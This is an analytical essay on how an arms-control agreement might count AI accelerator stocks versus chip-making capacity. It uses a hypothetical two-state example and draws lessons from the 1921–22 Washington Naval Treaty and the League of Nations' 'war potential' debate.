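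A fab that nobody has started building is too slow to count as a sudden shift, as long as others notice the construction and can respond. A fab that is waiting for one missing component could cause such a shift. Powell shows that even a small concession can cause a war if it produces a large jump in power, as a mountain pass might for an army. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) could have a similar effect on chip production. A country with a large surplus of logic dies gains almost nothing from another logic fab but a great deal from its first good memory plant.

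Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. This seems right for national economies, which seldom grow more than a few per cent a year faster than their rivals. The world's accelerator stock grew far faster, tripling in 2025. But if two countries both triple their stocks, the ratio between them stays the same. A commitment problem arises only if one expects to grow much faster than the other.

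Powell describes another way that peace can fail, even without a shift in power. A state may decide that one attempt to remove a threat would cost less than deterring it forever. This could matter for accelerators because they wear out. A country that relied on a large installed stock to offset a rival's idle factories would have to keep replacing that stock, while the rival paid only to keep its factories usable.

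### Four ways to count

In a hypothetical case, one state, Arden, has the AI chips and another, Borland, has the factories to make them, including enough memory and packaging capacity for every accelerator its logic fabs could supply.

| | Arden | Borland |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock (H100-equivalents) | 12 million | 4 million |
| Current output per month | 0.1 million | 0.2 million |
| Latent capacity per month | none | 0.8 million |
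| Conversion time for latent capacity | – | 9 months |

The simplest rule counts only installed chips, which makes Arden three times as strong as Borland. This is the right measure for a crisis that lasts a few weeks, and it avoids having to cover phone factories. Over a longer period, however, the rule misses Borland's production capacity. If the two countries agreed on an equal limit of 12 million accelerators, Borland could reach it in about 15 months by using all its capacity, then keep its lines running for export. If it later broke the limit, it could keep the accelerators meant for export and add a million a month without first converting any factories.

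Counting capacity alone reverses the ranking. Borland could make 12 million accelerators a year and Arden 1.2 million, so Borland counts as ten times as strong. This rule suits an agreement meant to last a decade or more, because by then the factories will have replaced most of today's accelerators. The main objection is that it ignores 12 million working accelerators, which could decide anything that happens in the next year. A country's score also wouldn't change if it doubled its installed stock by importing chips.

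A third rule adds the stock to whatever a state could produce within the warning period, the time between the start of a violation and the point at which others can respond effectively:

counted strength = stock + current output × W + latent capacity × (W − T)

Here W is the warning period and T is the conversion time, both in months. If W is shorter than T, the last term is zero. Lines that already make accelerators count from the first day because they have a steady supply on the way. With a 12-month warning period, Arden has 12 + 1.2 = 13.2 million. Borland has 4 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 8.8 million, where the first 2.4 comes from its running lines and the second from three months of its latent capacity.

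This rule comes closest to the quantity in the commitment problem, since it measures how far the balance could move before anyone could stop it. But the result depends heavily on W. Borland overtakes Arden when W reaches about 17 months, so Arden's negotiators would argue for a long warning period and Borland's for a short one. Even with W fixed at 12 months, if Borland's latent capacity were twice the estimate, or its conversion time six months instead of nine, its total would rise to 11.2 million, still below Arden's. If both were true, the total would be 16 million, above Arden's. Errors of that size are realistic, since estimates of SMIC's advanced wafer capacity differ more than twofold.

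The last rule sets separate ceilings on stock and output. Suppose each state may install up to 12 million accelerators and make up to 2.4 million a year. Borland then catches up slowly, reaching 6.4 million after one year and 11.2 million after three. This rule has a considerable practical advantage because nobody has to decide how many accelerators a factory is worth. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran likewise set separate limits on uranium and centrifuges. Scher and colleagues also limit both chips and chip production in their draft treaty, and they list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

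A limit on output, however, still lets a country keep unused capacity. Borland could obey both limits, reach 12 million chips and still have idle lines able to make another 0.8 million a month. If it then broke the agreement, it would have 16.8 million chips after one year and 40.8 million after three. Arden, running its own factories throughout, would have 13.2 million and 15.6 million at the same points. If Borland had dismantled the idle lines first, it would have 14.4 million and 19.2 million, a much smaller lead.

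The table compares the four rules. For separate ceilings it shows the stocks if both states comply, and it ignores retirements throughout.

| Rule | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock only | Arden, 3 to 1 | Arden, 3 to 1 | Arden, 3 to 1 |
| Capacity only | Borland, 10 to 1 | Borland, 10 to 1 | Borland, 10 to 1 |
| Stock plus possible additions | Arden, 12.3 million to 4.6 | Arden, 13.2 million to 8.8 | Borland, 32.8 million to 15.6 |
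| Separate ceilings | Arden, 12 million to 4.6 | Arden, 12 million to 6.4 | Arden, 12 million to 11.2 |

The choice of rule would have mattered less for the United States and China at the end of 2025, when the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents and China had about 1.9 million. On the rough path used earlier for Chinese output, China would add only about 2.4 million over the following three years. After a 36-month warning period, it would still have less than a third of the American stock, even if the United States added nothing.

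The same path gives a different result from the start of 2029, when China could add about 19 million within 24 months, more than enough to pass an American stock frozen at 14 million. With 12 months' warning, China would still be well behind. All these figures count Taiwan's and South Korea's factories for neither side. Counting them for the United States, as its allies' factories, would keep it ahead in every case.

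### Unfinished battleships at Washington

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning many capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington that November by proposing to stop all this construction and fix the balance roughly where it stood. He then had to decide what to do about half-built ships.

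Hughes explained his method in a State Department telegram to Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. The Americans had taken existing strength and added unfinished ships in proportion to the work done, so a half-built battleship counted for about half. By this measure Japan had closer to 50% than 60% of American strength, and Hughes presented his offer of 60% as generous. He refused to adjust the ratio for "general assumptions of national needs" because he thought that would restart the competition.

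Other ways of counting would have given Japan more. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* lists the capital ships each country had completed by 1920 and would have had by 1926 if it had carried out its plans:

| What counts | Japanese strength as a share of American |
|---|---|
| Ships completed by 1920 | 59% (10 ships to 17) |
| Existing tonnage plus work done on unfinished ships | 50–55%, by Hughes' estimate |
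| Completed and planned ships, 1926 | 74% (26 ships to 35) |
| Agreed ratio | 60% |

The first and third figures are based on numbers of ships and the second on tonnage, so they are only roughly comparable. The 74% figure also holds only if Japan could have afforded its programme. The American plans were doubtful too, since Congress might well have refused to pay for them. Forecasts of future strength were therefore easier to dispute than measures of construction already done.

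Japan's navy wanted 70%, the share it thought it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the main American terms over strong protests from his officers. But Japan insisted on keeping one new battleship, the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed among the unfinished ships to scrap. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it, according to the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*.

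Measured by work done, the dispute concerned a very small fraction of one ship. The American plan made the difference much larger, because a finished ship could be kept while an unfinished one had to be scrapped. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, the talks reached deadlock on 30 November. Hughes told the British and Japanese delegates that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build. By mid-December Japan was allowed to keep the ship, as the Aust. and N.Z. Cable Association's *Disarmament* reported. The United States could complete two more of its own, and Britain could build two new ones. The dispute over one ship had therefore added five ships to Hughes' original plan, though the United States and Britain agreed to scrap older ships in exchange.

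A few weeks before the conference, Britain formally ordered four huge ships that the Treasury had no intention of paying for. Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that Britain ordered them purely to have something to trade. When Britain gave the ships up, the conference credited it with their tonnage. According to the same Australian and New Zealand cable service, France based a claim on ships it had never built. It ended up with a third as much tonnage as Britain or the United States.

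The Washington Naval Treaty covered capital ships "built or building" (FCDO, 1924). *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, Salmond's (1922) report as New Zealand's delegate, states that the United States gave up 30 ships, including 15 unfinished ships on which it had already spent $332 million. The permanent limits were 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 tons for Japan.

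The Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the number or size of shipyards. It did stop its members from preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry heavy guns, which was a small restriction on latent capacity. The defence analyst Costlow notes that it also froze fortifications on certain Pacific islands. Fleets need bases near the fighting, so this affected how much of its navy each country could use. A naval critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* considered the ship ratio a minor detail compared with Japan's other gains.

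Ignoring industrial capacity was a large concession to Japan. Its economy was only 18% the size of America's, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, and Japan expected to lose a building race. The treaty allowed Japan a fleet only 60% the size of America's, but it also limited the American fleet, which the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives as a reason Japan accepted the lower ratio. The United States gave up an industrial advantage that it might never have used. Costlow concludes more generally that arms control usually ratifies decisions states have already made.

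The limits on capital ships held until the mid-1930s, but competition moved to other ships. As Salmond reported, the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and left destroyers, submarines and aircraft almost entirely unrestricted. A trade journal of the time, preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, put American construction of unrestricted types at 52 vessels and 116,000 tons. It also said another conference was likely around 1929. If that conference again based its ratios on existing strength, the country that built the most in the meantime would get the best ratio.

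Japan left the naval treaty system at the end of 1936. After 1941, American shipyards outbuilt Japan's by a wide margin, so the treaty ratio had been a poor guide to a long war. It had still been good enough for more than a decade, because a battleship took around three years to build and everyone could see it on the slipway, so an idle shipyard could not upset the balance by surprise. Chip production lines switched to AI chips can deliver in less than a third of that time, and the switch is not visible from outside.

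### War potential at the League of Nations

The League of Nations took up the wider question in 1926, when a commission met in Geneva to prepare a general disarmament conference. The peace treaty of 1919 had limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, but France still had reason to worry because Germany had many more people and a stronger industrial base. French delegates wanted the commission to consider each country's "war potential", including the factories and raw materials it could use to make arms. Britain and others wanted to compare only peacetime forces.

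The commission's questions for negotiators came close to the third counting rule, since they included how long different states would need to turn peacetime armaments into wartime ones. But nobody agreed on how many divisions a steel mill or a railway should count for, and a country could not realistically promise to have less industry. The commission's experts concluded that only peacetime forces could be limited directly.

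France, however, insisted on leaving out its own reserves, a large pool of men trained through conscription whom it could call up within weeks. Each side wanted to include the kind of latent strength that the other had. Under the third rule, a one-month warning period would have included the French reservists but almost none of Germany's factories, while a two-year period would have included both.

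The draft convention of December 1930 set out ways to limit peacetime soldiers, warships and military spending, but left the numbers blank. It did not limit industrial potential or French reservists. The full conference opened in February 1932. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the talks lapsed the next year without a treaty, so the League's choice to leave these out was never tested. German rearmament soon showed that France had been right to fear German industry. Counting industry might still not have saved the conference, since Germany was demanding equality and would hardly have accepted a smaller army on the grounds that it had better factories.

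The 1919 treaty limited Germany's capacity to make arms as well as its forces. Germany could make arms only in factories that the victors approved, and Allied inspectors stayed until early 1927. The victors could impose these limits because Germany had been defeated, and they accepted no equivalent limits on themselves. An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on that kind of pressure.

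Governments do not seem to have reopened this debate over AI chips. No public account of the 2026 talks between the United States and China appears to mention counting factories toward a balance, although officials may have discussed it privately. The known negotiations over chips have mainly been about who may buy them.

### Objections and replies

Counting capacity could penalise civilian industry. A country that makes a lot of phones would not want that to weaken its position in AI talks. This is a serious difficulty in Chadefaux's model, where states can fairly easily trade away a resource that is useful only in a fight. If the resource also makes them rich, reassuring a rival may require giving up too much, and bargaining can fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. He notes that China might not accept slower growth just to calm its neighbours.

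Counting only the capacity to make complete accelerators removes much of the problem with civilian fabs, because a phone-chip fab adds nothing without spare high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity. However, a breakthrough in HBM production would suddenly make a large civilian logic industry count.

Governments could also monitor capacity without capping it. Chadefaux describes how the European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Germany's economy could keep growing while France could monitor the industries needed for a new war. The authority could impose fines but had no military or police force to back them, so early warning was a large part of its value.

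Under the third rule, earlier warning lowers a country's counted strength. If inspectors inside Borland's factories cut the warning period from 24 months to 12, Borland's counted strength would fall from 20.8 million to 8.8 million, and it could justify keeping more accelerators. A country with many factories would therefore have a selfish reason to let inspectors in, which it would not have under a stock-only rule.

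Another objection is that counting capacity rewards states for hiding reserves. Borland could understate its yields or keep memory stacks off the books, and the stacks would be especially valuable because they can be turned into accelerators so quickly. This is true, but counting only chips rewards hiding chips, which are much easier to conceal than a factory. A state can also gain by exaggerating its capacity, as Britain did with the four capital ships it ordered in 1921, which existed mostly on paper. A state wants to look strong before an agreement fixes the shares and within its limits afterwards, so inspectors would have to check for invented factories first and concealed ones later.

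The most worrying objection is that naming factories as a source of national strength would invite attacks on them. Fabs are few, fragile and slow to replace, and Iran's enrichment plants became targets in 2025. But leaving a factory out of a treaty would not stop a rival from fearing it. By Fearon's logic, leaving it out is more dangerous, because the rival sees a shift in power coming and has been offered nothing in return, whereas counting it at least allows a trade.

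A better argument for giving factories less weight is that they are vulnerable to attack. Capacity that would not survive the first weeks of a war adds nothing to a country's strength in that war, however long the warning period. Installed accelerators are partly open to the same objection, since some 60 large sites account for about a quarter of the world's computing power. But if the only good memory plant is bombed, the country cannot replace the accelerators it loses when its data centres are hit.

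Ignoring capacity rewards countries for building factories before they sign. Negotiators could choose an earlier cut-off date and refuse credit for anything begun later. They would then have to decide how to treat every plant that was nearly ready on that date, as they did with the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes' sliding scale, which counts unfinished work by the share completed, is fairer, but it suits fabs poorly because half a set of chipmaking tools may produce no chips.

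The third rule can instead use the date when a plant is expected to deliver its first accelerators, so nobody has to decide whether the plant is finished. Suppose a new plant will deliver 0.5 million accelerators a month, starting in ten months. It counts for 1 million accelerators if the warning period is 12 months and 13 million if it is 36 months. A one-month construction delay lowers either total by 0.5 million.
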